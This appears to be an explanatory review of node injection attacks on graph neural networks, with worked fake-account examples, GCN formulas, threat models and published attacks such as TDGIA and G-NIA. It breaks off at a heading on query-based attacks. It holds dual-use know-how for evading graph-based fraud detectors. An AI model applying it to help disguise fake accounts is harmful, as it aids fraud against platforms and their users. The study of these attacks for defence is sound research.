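# Node injection attacks on graph neural networks, and defences by model slicing and input-graph screening

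## What is a graph neural network, and what does it mean to inject a node?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. For each node, the network computes a list of numbers, called a representation, by combining the node's own data with its neighbours' data. It usually repeats this step once or twice, then uses the final representation to predict, for instance, whether an account is fake or which subject a scientific paper belongs to. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default class of model for relational data, with uses from fraud detection and recommendation to drug discovery and weather forecasting.

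When a model's prediction for one node depends on that node's neighbours, an outsider who can add nodes to the graph may be able to change the prediction without altering the node itself. Researchers call this a node injection attack, or graph injection attack. Defenders can screen the graph before the model processes it, for example by cutting edges between nodes with very different features. They can also examine the trained model and extract the part that produced a suspect prediction, which is called a model slice.

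### Finding fake accounts on a review site

Suppose the staff of a review site want to find fake accounts. Each account is a node, and its features are data the site already holds: the account's age, number of reviews and average star rating. An edge joins two accounts that have reviewed the same product. Staff have investigated a few accounts and labelled each one real or fake, and they want a model to label the rest. This task is called node classification. In *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) define the problem in the same way, with a graph, optional features, some labelled accounts, and a function that assigns "real" or "fake" to every node.

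Suppose a graph has four accounts. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 belong to real customers who all reviewed the same kettle. Account 4 is fake, and it reviewed one product in common with account 3, a lamp. The graph therefore has four edges: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. Account 4 is the target node, because its owner wants the model to classify it as real.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan argue that edges are useful because a fraudster can write any profile but has much less control over an account's position in the network. Using the edges can also make predictions much more accurate. In *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) tried to predict which Reddit community a post came from. A classifier that ignored the graph reached an F1 score of 0.585 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while a GNN that averaged over neighbouring posts reached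 0.950.

### Message passing and the graph convolutional network

The repeated step is called message passing. In the general scheme of *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), the network computes a message from each neighbour, sums the messages, and uses the sum and the node's old representation to compute its new one. A simple variant of GraphSAGE, Hamilton and colleagues' model, takes the mean of the neighbours' vectors, appends it to the node's own vector, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function. The order of the neighbours doesn't affect the result, and every node shares the same weights. After one round, account 4's representation reflects account 3. After two rounds, it also reflects accounts 1 and 2, which are two edges away.

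Much of the research on attacks uses a particular GNN, the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers, meaning two rounds of message passing, the whole model fits on one line:

**Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂)**

- **X** is the feature matrix. It has one row for each of the n nodes and one column for each of the d features.
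- **Â** is a normalised form of the adjacency matrix A, which has n rows and n columns and holds a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. To get Â, add 1s down the diagonal of A so that every node counts as its own neighbour, then divide the entry for nodes i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i, itself included. In matrix notation, Â = D̃^(−1/2)(A + I)D̃^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D̃ holds the numbers dᵢ on its diagonal.
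- **W₁** and **W₂** are the weights. W₁ has d rows and h columns, and W₂ has h rows and C columns, where C is the number of classes and the designer picks h.
- **σ** is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- **softmax** turns each row of scores into probabilities that sum to 1.
- **Z** is the output. The entry in row v and column c is the probability that node v belongs to class c.

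The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The product ÂX replaces each node's features with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. Account 4 has d₄ = 2, so its own features get weight 1/2 in its sum. Account 3 has three neighbours and itself, so d₃ = 4 and its features get weight 1/√8, or about 0.35, in account 4's sum. A neighbour with 99 neighbours would get 1/√200, or about 0.07, so accounts with many neighbours count for less. W₁ then recombines the mixed features, σ sets negative values to zero, the second Â mixes across neighbours again, and W₂ turns the result into one score per class.

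Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ until the model gives high probability to the correct class of each labelled node. This requires few labels. Kipf and Welling used 20 per class, although their model also used the features of every node.

The size of neither weight matrix depends on n, so a model trained on four accounts can run on five if the fifth has the same kinds of features. Kipf and Welling worked with a fixed graph, but Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE to handle nodes that arrive after training, because new posts and users constantly appear in production systems. Some GNNs cannot process such nodes, and Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) had to leave three published fraud detectors out of their attack experiments in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* for this reason.

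### Adding nodes and editing them

Suppose the owner of account 4 opens a new account, number 5, and has it review a product that only account 4 has reviewed. The adjacency matrix grows by one row and one column:

```
            1  2  3  4 |  5
       1    0  1  1  0 |  0
       2    1  0  1  0 |  0
A' =   3    1  1  0  1 |  0
       4    0  0  1  0 |  1
            -----------+---
       5    0  0  0  1 |  0
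```

The upper-left block is the old matrix A, entry for entry. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, write the general case for any number of injected nodes in the same way:

```
A' =  | A     V   |        X' =  | X   |
      | V^T   A_I |              | X_I |
```

V records the edges between original and injected nodes, V^T is V with its rows and columns swapped, A_I records the edges among injected nodes, and X_I holds the injected nodes' features. The attacker chooses V, A_I and X_I but leaves A and X unchanged. Some attacks are narrower. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022), for example, sets A_I to zero, so its injected nodes never connect to one another. Although A stays the same, the part of the normalised matrix Â that covers the original nodes does change, because account 4 now has an extra neighbour to share its weights with. This is one way the new account affects account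 4's prediction.

A graph modification attack changes A and X directly. The attacker might delete the edge 3–4 or alter account 1's average rating. Early research on attacking GNNs mostly assumed this power, but Zou and colleagues object that attackers seldom have it. In a citation network, it is hard to change a paper's references after publication but comparatively easy to publish a fake paper. Fang and colleagues make the same point about other people's profiles and friendships on a social network. On the review site, an attacker would need the customer's password or access to the database to edit account 1, but only has to fill in a sign-up form to open account 5. The distinction is a little artificial for accounts the fraudster owns, since the owner of account 4 can also edit it, and that would count as modification.

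New accounts are also cheap. Most platforms ask new users to confirm a one-time code sent by text message, and sellers offer these confirmations for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of their daily price, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) reported prices as low as 8 cents.

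Getting the right edges may be harder than getting the accounts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan point out that on a friendship network, the other user has to accept the request. A review site doesn't require consent, but one review can create several edges at once. If account 5 reviews the kettle, it gains edges to accounts 1, 2 and 3, whether or not its owner wants all three. The standard definition of node injection includes neither restriction and lets the attacker pick edges one by one up to some limit, which probably makes the attacks look somewhat stronger than they would be in practice.

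### Timing, access and budgets

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can do and know. Results in this field mean little without one.

Attacks differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the model's weights are already fixed, and the attacker changes the graph only when the model makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the injected nodes are present during training, so they influence the weights too. Researchers disagree about which is more realistic. Choi and colleagues favour evasion because corrupting a very large training set takes too many resources. Fang and colleagues favour poisoning, which they consider harder because the model retrains on the altered graph. The answer surely depends on the platform. If a site retrains every week, an injected account that survives until the next run becomes training data anyway. Timing also affects success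 rates. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), an attack called Nettack, limited to a single change on the Cora citation network, succeeded 26.65% of the time as evasion and 32.56% as poisoning. Nettack is a modification attack, so these figures indicate the size of the gap but don't directly measure it for injection.

Attackers also differ in what they can access. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker does not, but the term covers such different levels of access that two black-box attacks may not be comparable. For Zou and colleagues, the attacker has the full original graph, its features, and the labels of the training and validation nodes. The attacker in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) can query the model and read the scores it returns. *PEANUT* (2026)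 assumes access to node embeddings, the GNN's internal representations of nodes, which is a lot to grant an outsider. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) is much more restrictive and allows only the true labels of a small group of nodes outside the training set.

An attacker who cannot inspect or query the target model can train a surrogate model to stand in for it. Zou and colleagues follow a typical procedure. They train the surrogate on the visible data, design injected nodes that fool it, and then use those nodes against the real target. Success depends on transfer, meaning that the two models make similar mistakes.

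Finally, the attacker has a budget. Zou and colleagues cap the number of injected nodes, the number of edges each may have, and the size of their feature values. Without these caps, an attacker could swamp the graph. The 2020 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition that made injection its attack task, allowed at most 500 new nodes in a citation network of more than 600,000, which is under 0.1%. But an attack that adds a tiny share of the graph's nodes can still be large relative to its target. In Choi and colleagues' experiments on Yelp reviews, the attacker injected about 25 reviews on average into a graph of 45,900, a similarly small share. These reviews had about 83 edges each, and their purpose was to disguise groups that averaged fewer than five fake reviews.

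### Homophily

Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to have the same label or similar features. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan measure it as the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label. In the four-account graph, three edges join real accounts to each other and one joins a real account to a fake one, so homophily is 0.75. Fang and colleagues calculate the share of each node's neighbours that have its label, then average these shares across all nodes. Accounts 1 and 2 score 1, account 3 scores 2/3 and account 4 scores 0, which gives an average of about 0.67. Fang and colleagues found averages of 0.88 for Cora, 0.91 for Citeseer and 0.89 for Pubmed, which are all citation networks.

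Adding account 5 raises the share of same-label edges from 3/4 to 4/5, because it and its only neighbour, account 4, are both fake. Yet the two accounts' features may be very different. Label-based homophily is a poor guide to injected nodes for this reason, and because nobody has labelled them yet. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a node's homophily from features alone, as the similarity between its features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Screening defences rely on similarity scores of this general kind.

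Homophily often doesn't hold in networks that contain fraud. Choi and colleagues note that fraudsters tend to connect to honest nodes as camouflage. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan cite a large study of Renren, a Chinese social network, which found that fake accounts often sat inside real communities instead of forming their own clusters.

### The datasets

Six graphs appear repeatedly in the evidence. Their sizes, given below, come from Kipf and Welling for the citation networks, Hamilton and colleagues for Reddit, *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) for ogbn-products, and Choi and colleagues for YelpChi.

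| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 papers | 5,429 citations | one of 7 topics |
| Citeseer | 3,327 papers | 4,732 citations | one of 6 topics |
| Pubmed | 19,717 papers | 44,338 citations | one of 3 topics |
| Reddit | 232,965 posts | join posts on which the same user commented; 492 per post on average | the post's community |
| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 Amazon products | 61,859,140 joint purchases | one of 47 product categories |
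| YelpChi | 45,900 reviews | 3,846,910 links between reviews with the same author, or of the same product with the same rating or in the same month | fake (6,656) or genuine |

The small citation networks dominate the literature but provide the weakest evidence. *Open Graph Benchmark* cites an audit that found that 42% of Cora's nodes and 62% of Citeseer's leak information between their features and their labels. Oddly, Kipf and Welling also treat every citation as an edge that runs both ways, so a new paper that cites an old one becomes the old paper's neighbour and affects the model's prediction for it. If information flowed only from a cited paper to the paper citing it, a fake paper could not influence an existing one until some existing paper cited it.

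YelpChi is the only one of the six that concerns deception. It is also the closest to the review site described here, although its nodes are reviews rather than accounts.

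## Why can one added node change the prediction for an existing node?

Most GNN layers take some kind of average over a node and its neighbours. Adding a neighbour adds a value to that average, and one extreme value can move it a long way.

Suppose the review site's model uses a single feature, a suspicion score. For each account, it takes the mean score of the account and its neighbours, then predicts "fake" if the mean is positive and "real" if it is negative. The target account is fake and scores +1. Its three neighbours score +1, +1 and −1. The mean of the four values is 0.5, so the model correctly predicts "fake". The target's owner then opens one new account with a score of −4 and connects it to the target. The mean of the five values is now −0.4, so the model predicts "real" for the target.

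If scores have to lie between −1 and 1, the owner needs more accounts:

| Injected accounts | Sum of scores | Number of scores | Mean | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | fake |
| One at −4 | −2 | 5 | −0.4 | real |
| One at −1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | fake |
| Two at −1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | tie |
| Three at −1 | −1 | 7 | −0.14 | real |

An injected node reduces the weight of the existing values in the mean and adds a value of its own, two effects that Zou and colleagues separate in their analysis. In the second row, the weight of each existing score falls from 1/4 to 1/5, which lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.4. The new score then lowers it by a further 0.8. The change in weights alone could not flip this prediction, because it only moves the mean towards zero.

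### Feature range, degree and budget

Suppose the model averages d values with mean m, and the attacker injects k nodes that each have the value −b. The new mean is (dm − kb)/(d + k), which is negative when kb is greater than dm. The attacker therefore needs more nodes if the feature range is narrow, the target has many neighbours, or those neighbours strongly support the current prediction. With 40 values averaging 0.5, the attacker would need 21 nodes at −1, six at −4, or one below −20 to make the mean negative.

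Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, calculated it for the weighted mean in a GCN. With n genuine inputs, it is 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible value, because one bad input is enough. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2. In the example, adding one score of −4 leaves the median at +1, and a more extreme score would do the same. But three such scores move the median to −1 and flip the prediction, so a high breakdown point limits how far the result can move but doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

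The breakdown point assumes that an attacker can make bad values as large as they like. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, point out that this isn't true of graphs, where an added edge brings in a node with finite features. On the review site, the form may cap a star rating at five, and an attacker can't make a new account ten years old. Zou and colleagues also limit features in their experiments, since a defender could easily filter out abnormal values. On the KDD Cup citation network, genuine features ran from −1.74 to 1.63, and injected ones had to stay between −1 and 1.

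Such limits are weaker than the table suggests, because real nodes have many features (100 in the KDD Cup data). Suppose a model multiplies each of 100 features by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker who sets every feature to −1 or 1, whichever lowers the total, gets a score of −10. A genuine node whose features vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1 would usually score within about 1.2 of zero, so the injected node's score is extreme even though each of its features is ordinary on its own.

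Chen, Li and colleagues tested how often one new neighbour with genuine features can change a node's prediction. They trained a two-layer GCN and tried every possible change to a single edge at each node. For 79.57% of nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer, adding a single edge to at least one of the existing nodes changed the prediction, while deleting an edge did so for about 14% in each. These were modification attacks, so the percentages aren't success rates for injection, but they show that most predictions in these graphs depend on very few inputs. The average node had about four neighbours in the version of Cora they used and 3.5 in Citeseer. Low degree only partly explains the result, since one added edge also changed the prediction for a Cora node that had 12 neighbours and was surrounded entirely by nodes of its own class.

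The GCN's weights of 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) also help an attacker, because they give a new account with few edges more weight than a busy one. If a target has 99 neighbours that each have 99 neighbours of their own, each old neighbour has a weight of about 0.01 after an injection. A new account connected only to the target has a weight of 1/√202, or about 0.07, which is seven times as much. If the attacker gives the new account 100 edges instead of one, the account can influence 100 targets, but its weight in each sum falls by a factor of about seven.

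### How far influence reaches

In a two-layer network, an injected node can change the target's prediction without being directly connected to it. In the original four-account example, we now take the mean twice before reading the sign, and we assume that the target's neighbours have no other neighbours. After the first round, the target has the value 0.5, its two suspicious neighbours have 1, and its other neighbour has 0. After the second, the target has (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.625.

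Now connect a new account with a score of −7 to one of the suspicious neighbours:

1. In the first round, that neighbour's value becomes (1 + 1 − 7)/3, or about −1.67. The target's value is still 0.5, because the new account is not its neighbour.
2. In the second round, the target averages 0.5, −1.67, 1 and 0. The result is about −0.04, so the prediction flips.

Chen, Li and colleagues call this process a cascading failure. The attack works here with any score below −6.5. If the new account were connected directly to the target, a score below about −4.14 would be enough. Even then, the score of −4 that flipped the one-layer model would narrowly fail, leaving the target at 0.02, because the second round brings in the neighbours' support again.

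A random walk explains the difference. In this example, the weight of the new account's score in the target's final value equals the probability that a two-step walk from the target ends at the new account. At each step, the walk is equally likely to stay at the current node or move to any one of its neighbours. The probability of ending at the new account is 1/4 × 1/3, or about 0.083, if it is attached to the intermediate neighbour, and 0.14 if it is attached directly to the target.

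*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general version. It measures the influence of node y on node x by how much a small change in y's input features would change x's final representation, summing the absolute values of all the partial derivatives of x's representation with respect to y's features. In a k-layer GCN that averages over neighbours, each node's share of the total influence on x equals, in expectation, the probability that a k-step random walk from x ends there. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the ReLU functions are equally likely to zero out any path through the network, but the influence patterns of trained GCNs looked similar to the random-walk probabilities.

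An injected node's features can reach any target within L hops in an L-layer network, but how much they affect the target depends on the graph's structure. Xu and colleagues note that random walks spread quickly in the dense core of a social network and slowly in its tree-like outskirts. A target in the core has many nodes within L hops, each with a tiny share of the influence, while a target on the outskirts has fewer, and each may have much more influence.

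Attacks that modify existing nodes similarly weaken with distance. In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) let an attacker change some of the features of one node. On Cora, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 53.4% when the attacker could edit the target itself, to 71.5% when the attacker edited a randomly chosen node near the target, and to 76.5% when that node had to be at least two hops away. An attacker who injects a node has the further advantage of choosing where to attach it.

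The L-hop limit applies to the injected node's features, but the node can also affect predictions slightly beyond that limit by changing the weights in a GCN's sums. In the four-account graph of the previous section, connecting a new account to account 3 raises account 3's degree from 4 to 5 and lowers its weight in account 4's sum from 0.35 to 1/√10, or 0.32. This changes even a one-layer GCN's output for account 4, which is two hops from the new account. This can't happen with a plain mean, because the weights depend only on the degree of the node doing the averaging.

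An injected node also doesn't need informative features. *PEANUT* analyses a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function, in which every injected node has only zeros as features. It shows that existing nodes' representations still change by SᵥSᵥᵀXΘ, where Sᵥ holds the weights of the edges between existing and injected nodes, X the original features and Θ the model's weights. SᵥSᵥᵀ links any two existing nodes that share an injected neighbour. A blank account connected to both account 4 and a group of trusted customers could therefore pass the customers' features on to account 4. The formula simplifies a real GCN by allowing fractional edge weights and assuming that the weights between existing nodes stay the same.

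### Why any model that uses edges is attackable

The examples so far all use averages. Zou and colleagues prove a result that covers other ways of combining neighbours too. It rests on three definitions:

- A model is **permutation invariant** if renumbering the nodes doesn't change any node's prediction. (Many mathematicians would call this equivariance.)
- A model is **structural-ignorant** if its predictions depend only on the node features. If two graphs have the same nodes and features but different edges, it gives the same predictions for both.
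- A model is **GIA-attackable**, after "graph injection attack", if some graph G₁ is an induced subgraph of a larger graph G₂ and the model gives different predictions for a node that appears in both. An induced subgraph consists of some of a graph's nodes and all the edges between them, so going from G₁ to G₂ is exactly what an injection does.

The lemma is that every permutation-invariant model that is not structural-ignorant is GIA-attackable. Since such a model uses edges, there must be two graphs with the same N nodes and features, but different edges, that lead to different predictions for some node t. Joining copies of these graphs only at t gives a graph with 2N − 1 nodes that contains both originals as induced subgraphs. If injection could never change a prediction, t would get the same prediction in the combined graph as in both originals, which is impossible because the predictions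 in the originals differ. Permutation invariance ensures that it doesn't matter which copy's nodes come first in the matrix.

For example, take the one-layer suspicion model and three accounts: t with a score of 0.5, p with 1 and q with −1. If t's only neighbour is p, the mean is 0.75 and the prediction is "fake". If its only neighbour is q, the mean is −0.25 and the prediction is "real". If t has both neighbours, the mean is about 0.17 and the prediction is "fake". Adding p to the second graph therefore changes the prediction for t, but adding q to the first does not.

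The lemma guarantees only that a successful injection exists for some graph and some node, not for the particular graph an attacker faces or for a label the attacker chooses. The construction injects N − 1 nodes, one fewer than the original graph contains, which for Cora would mean 2,707 fake papers. Their features are copied from existing nodes, so the proof needs no abnormal values, but it doesn't establish what features a smaller attack would require. Evidence about smaller attacks has to come from experiments. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021), one injected node with one edge was enough for 94.98% to 100% of targets, depending on the dataset.

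The lemma does apply to defended models. A GNN that first removes suspicious edges is still permutation invariant if its screening rule ignores node numbers, and it still uses the remaining edges, so some injection can change one of its predictions. The lemma doesn't limit the attacker's budget, so a defence may still rule out every successful attack within a given budget. A model that ignored edges would be immune, but it would lose any accuracy gained from using them.

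### Comparing injection with modification

An attacker who can edit the existing graph might seem to have the stronger position. Chen and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on unnoticeability, prove that under certain conditions an attacker who can only inject nodes does at least as much damage. The conditions are:

- The model is a linearised GNN, **H = ÂᵏXΘ**, which is a k-layer GCN without the nonlinear functions. Its weights are fixed before the attack.
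- No node in the original graph is isolated.
- Both attackers use the best strategy available to them.
- Both budgets are small compared with the graph. The injection budget, counted in nodes, is no larger than the modification budget, counted in changes to edges and features.

The proof converts each modification into an injection. Suppose the modifier adds an edge between the target u and another node v. The injector instead adds a node w, connects it to both u and v, and picks features for w that have the same effect on u. In one layer, the new edge would add X_v/√((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1)) to u's sum, where dᵤ and dᵥ are the degrees of u and v, each counting itself. The injected node has degree 3, so it adds X_w/√(3(dᵤ + 1)). The two are equal when

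**X_w = √(3/(dᵥ + 1)) X_v**

Since v is not isolated, dᵥ is at least 2 and the factor is at most 1. If v has ten neighbours, for instance, dᵥ is 11 and the factor is 0.5. The injected node's features are therefore a copy of v's, possibly scaled down, and stay within the permitted range. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to more layers by induction, and replace deleted edges and edited features with a single node attached to u. The injector can then adjust w's features to do more damage, while the modifier has to use v with its existing features.

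The theorem supports a narrower claim than "injection is more powerful". It relies on scaling features, which must therefore be continuous. In the standard version of Cora, a feature records only whether a word appears in a paper, so it can't be halved. The theorem also treats one added edge as equivalent to one new node with two edges and a full set of features, so equal budgets let the injector change more. The new node matches the added edge's effect on u but not necessarily on v, which also gains a new neighbour. This matters less when the attacker has a single target than when the aim is to lower accuracy across the graph.

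The assumption of linearity is probably the biggest restriction. Chen and colleagues use Xu and colleagues' random-walk theorem to extend the result to ordinary GCNs and GraphSAGE, but only in expectation and with the same assumption about paths. They also acknowledge that methods developed on linearised models adapt poorly to GNNs with normalisation layers. In their experiments on an undefended model, injection consistently did more damage than modification.

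### Why the same freedom lowers homophily

Being free to adjust w's features also makes the injected node stand out. Before any adjustment, w's feature vector points in the same direction as v's, and cosine similarity depends only on direction, so w is exactly as similar to the target as v is. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker then improves w's features with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step towards greater damage and moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. They prove that these steps never increase w's similarity to the target when the features are idealised to encode each node's class directly.

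Their written proof uses two classes, where the result is almost trivial. Nodes of different classes have feature vectors that point in opposite directions, so their similarity starts at −1 and can't fall further. The effect is visible with three classes. Let a class A node have features (1, −0.5, −0.5) and a class B node (−0.5, 1, −0.5), with every value limited to the range from −0.5 to 1. A modifier who connects a class A target to a class B node creates an edge with a similarity of −0.5. An injector can start from the same class B features and raise the third value to 0, a combination that no genuine node in this idealised graph has. This lowers the similarity to −0.73, and also makes class C more likely and class A less likely.

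Chen and colleagues define a node's homophily by how similar its features are to those of its neighbours, so a less similar neighbour tends to lower the target's score. They conclude that the target's homophily after injection is no higher than after the corresponding modification. In their plots of all nodes in attacked graphs, injection produced a separate group of unusually low homophily values, while modification changed the distribution only slightly.

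The difference should be largest for well-protected targets. Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit on how similar a single injected node can be to its target if the attack is to succeed. This limit is lower when the target has more neighbours, higher homophily, or features that point more clearly to the correct class. The averaging example has a similar condition, since a single injected score must be below −dm, which is −2 for the original target and −20 for the target with 40 values. Attackers can avoid some of this loss of homophily by making the injected node more similar to the target, but the attack then does less damage.

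## How are injected nodes crafted, and how much damage do they do?

An attacker who injects nodes must choose their features and where to attach them. Zou and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker tries to minimise the number of correct predictions on a set of target nodes. The budget limits the attacker to b injected nodes, d edges per injected node, and a maximum feature value.

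A count of correct predictions is awkward to optimise, because it doesn't change until a prediction flips. Attacks therefore use a smoother measure of the model's loss. Tao and colleagues, for example, minimise the margin, added up over all targets:

**margin(t) = Z′(t, yₜ) − max Z′(t, k), taken over classes k ≠ yₜ**

Here yₜ is the correct class of target t, and Z′ holds the model's output probabilities after the injection. If the review site's model gives account 4 a probability of 0.8 for "fake" and 0.2 for "real", the margin is 0.6. Lowering the margin brings the attack closer to success, and the attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero.

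An edge either exists or doesn't, and in citation datasets such as Cora each feature is also 0 or 1, so even an attacker who knows the model can't adjust them smoothly by gradient descent. The attacker could treat them as continuous and round the result, but rounding can ruin the solution, because the gradient shows the effect of a tiny change and not of a jump from 0 to 1. Trying every option is impractical, since there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 features out of 1,000, as Ju, Fan and colleagues point out in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022). The choices of edges and features also depend on each other, since the best features for a node depend on what it is attached to.

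### The first attacks

In *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used a greedy algorithm to craft fake nodes. The nodes start with no features and no links to other nodes. At each step, the algorithm calculates the gradient for every possible edge and feature, then sets the edge and the feature with the largest gradients to 1. It stops when the total number of 1s reaches the budget.

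On Cora, the attack targeted 100 randomly chosen papers and added about 68 fake nodes (2.5% of the graph), with around ten links each. The GCN's accuracy on the targets fell from 81% to 3%, while randomly generated fake nodes only lowered it to 79%. However, the budget was generous, allowing nearly seven new links per target in a graph where the average paper has four. The attack was much less effective against well-connected nodes. In one run on Citeseer, accuracy on targets with five links or fewer fell from 78% to below 4%, but the model still correctly classified every target with more than 20 links.

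Wang and colleagues also attacked a version of GraphSAGE on Reddit, which has continuous features, targeting single posts. Adding fake nodes cut accuracy from 98% to 7%, while changing existing edges cut it only to 95%. They suggested that continuous features make it easier for a fake node to introduce something new, and later results mostly support this.

The next approach was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. NIPA, a poisoning attack that Sun and colleagues published in 2019, uses it to choose the injected nodes' edges and labels one at a time. It sets their features by adding random noise to the average features of existing nodes. Tao and colleagues reimplemented NIPA and could reproduce its published results only if they left these features as fractions. When they rounded them to 0 or 1, like the features of every real paper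 in Citeseer, NIPA did about as well as random injection in their evasion tests. Much of its reported damage therefore probably came from features that no real paper could have. NIPA was also too slow for Zou and colleagues to run on their large graphs.

### TDGIA: picking weakly connected targets

Zou and colleagues' own attack, TDGIA, simplifies the search by choosing edges first and features second. It is an evasion attack that works through a surrogate model:

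1. Train the surrogate, and use its predictions in place of the targets' unknown labels.
2. Give every target v a score, μᵥ = (αpᵥ + 1 − α)λᵥ, where λᵥ = k₁/√(deg(v)·d) + k₂/deg(v). Here pᵥ is the surrogate's current probability for the target's label, deg(v) is the target's number of neighbours, and α, k₁ and k₂ are constants.
3. Connect a small batch of injected nodes to the targets with the highest scores.
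4. Adjust the injected nodes' features by gradient descent so that pᵥ falls across the targets.
5. Return to step 2 with the next batch, until the budget runs out.

The two terms in λᵥ are the weights that a new neighbour would receive in a GCN and in a model that takes a plain mean. Both are larger for targets with few neighbours. If k₁ and k₂ are equal and d is 100, λᵥ is about 17 times as high for a target with two neighbours as for a target with 50. The factor containing pᵥ directs later batches towards targets that the surrogate still classifies correctly.

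In step 4, TDGIA minimises max(r + ln pᵥ, 0)², which is zero once pᵥ falls below e⁻ʳ, so targets where the attack has already succeeded stop affecting the optimisation. Minimising ln pᵥ directly would focus the optimisation mostly on those targets, because the slope, 1/pᵥ, grows without limit as pᵥ approaches zero. TDGIA also passes each feature through a sine function scaled to the permitted range, because cutting values off at the limit would give them a gradient of zero and leave them stuck there.

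The main test of TDGIA used the KDD Cup citation network, with 50,000 target papers and the competition's 12 best defences. TDGIA injected 500 nodes. The rules allowed 100 edges per node, but Zou and colleagues used at most 88 because most of the defences filtered out nodes with close to 100. The attack therefore added at most 44,000 edges, fewer than one per target. Average accuracy, weighted towards the defences that held up best, fell from 68.57% to 60.49%. This drop of 8.08 points was more than twice the best competition entry's 3.70. Much of the drop came from the choice of edges, since connecting the nodes uniformly or at random did only about half as much damage. On ogbn-arxiv, another citation network, TDGIA lowered weighted average accuracy across seven models by 12.81 points.

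TDGIA's eight-point drop is much smaller than the 78-point drop that Wang and colleagues report, but TDGIA had far fewer edges per target and was tested on models built to resist attack. Zou and colleagues report that most of the top attacks could cut the accuracy of a plain GCN from 68.37% to below 35%. Some leading defences got much of their strength from layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each node's representation.

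### G-NIA: one node and one edge

Tao and colleagues asked how little an attacker needs. Their first method, which optimises one node and one edge from scratch for each target, produced the success rates of 94.98% to 100% mentioned earlier. It takes about a second per target and learns nothing it can reuse. G-NIA replaces it with a trained generator that is about 500 times faster:

1. A small neural network generates the injected node's features. Its inputs are the surrogate's representation of the target and the model weights for two classes: the correct one and the likeliest wrong one. The output is scaled to the range of features found in the graph.
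2. A second network takes those features and scores the possible attachment points, which are the target and its direct neighbours.
3. A technique called Gumbel-Top-k turns the scores into an edge. It adds random noise to them and applies a sharpened softmax, which gives values close to 0 or 1 that still have useful gradients. It selects binary features in the same way. In the real attack, G-NIA rounds the values to exactly 0 or 1.
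4. During training, the algorithm adds the node to the graph, calculates the margin on the surrogate, and updates both networks to lower it.

The generator trained on one set of target nodes and then attacked others it hadn't seen. It raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 8.15% to 99.90% on Reddit and from 21.01% to 98.76% on ogbn-products. These results depend heavily on the setting.

The graphs were small samples. Tao and colleagues cut Reddit down to 10,004 posts with an average of 3.7 links each, compared with 492 in the full dataset, so the result is weak evidence about the full graph.

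Features mattered just as much. Reddit and ogbn-products have continuous features, while Citeseer's are binary. On Citeseer, even the slow optimisation method reached only 86.97% when the injected paper could contain no more vocabulary words than an average paper. The 94.98% figure comes from allowing as many as the wordiest paper in the dataset.

The main results also assume white-box access, as Ju and colleagues note. Tao and colleagues ran a separate test in which G-NIA trained on a GCN and then attacked two unfamiliar models: GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP, which spreads predictions across the graph over many steps. Here are the misclassification rates:

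| Dataset | GAT, before | GAT, after | APPNP, before | APPNP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 8.45% | 94.60% | 6.65% | 99.85% |
| ogbn-products | 24.34% | 95.00% | 18.58% | 99.14% |
| Citeseer | 21.09% | 36.49% | 19.91% | 28.91% |

With continuous features, the attacker barely needed to know the model. With binary features, most of the attack's power disappeared.

### Attacks that query the model

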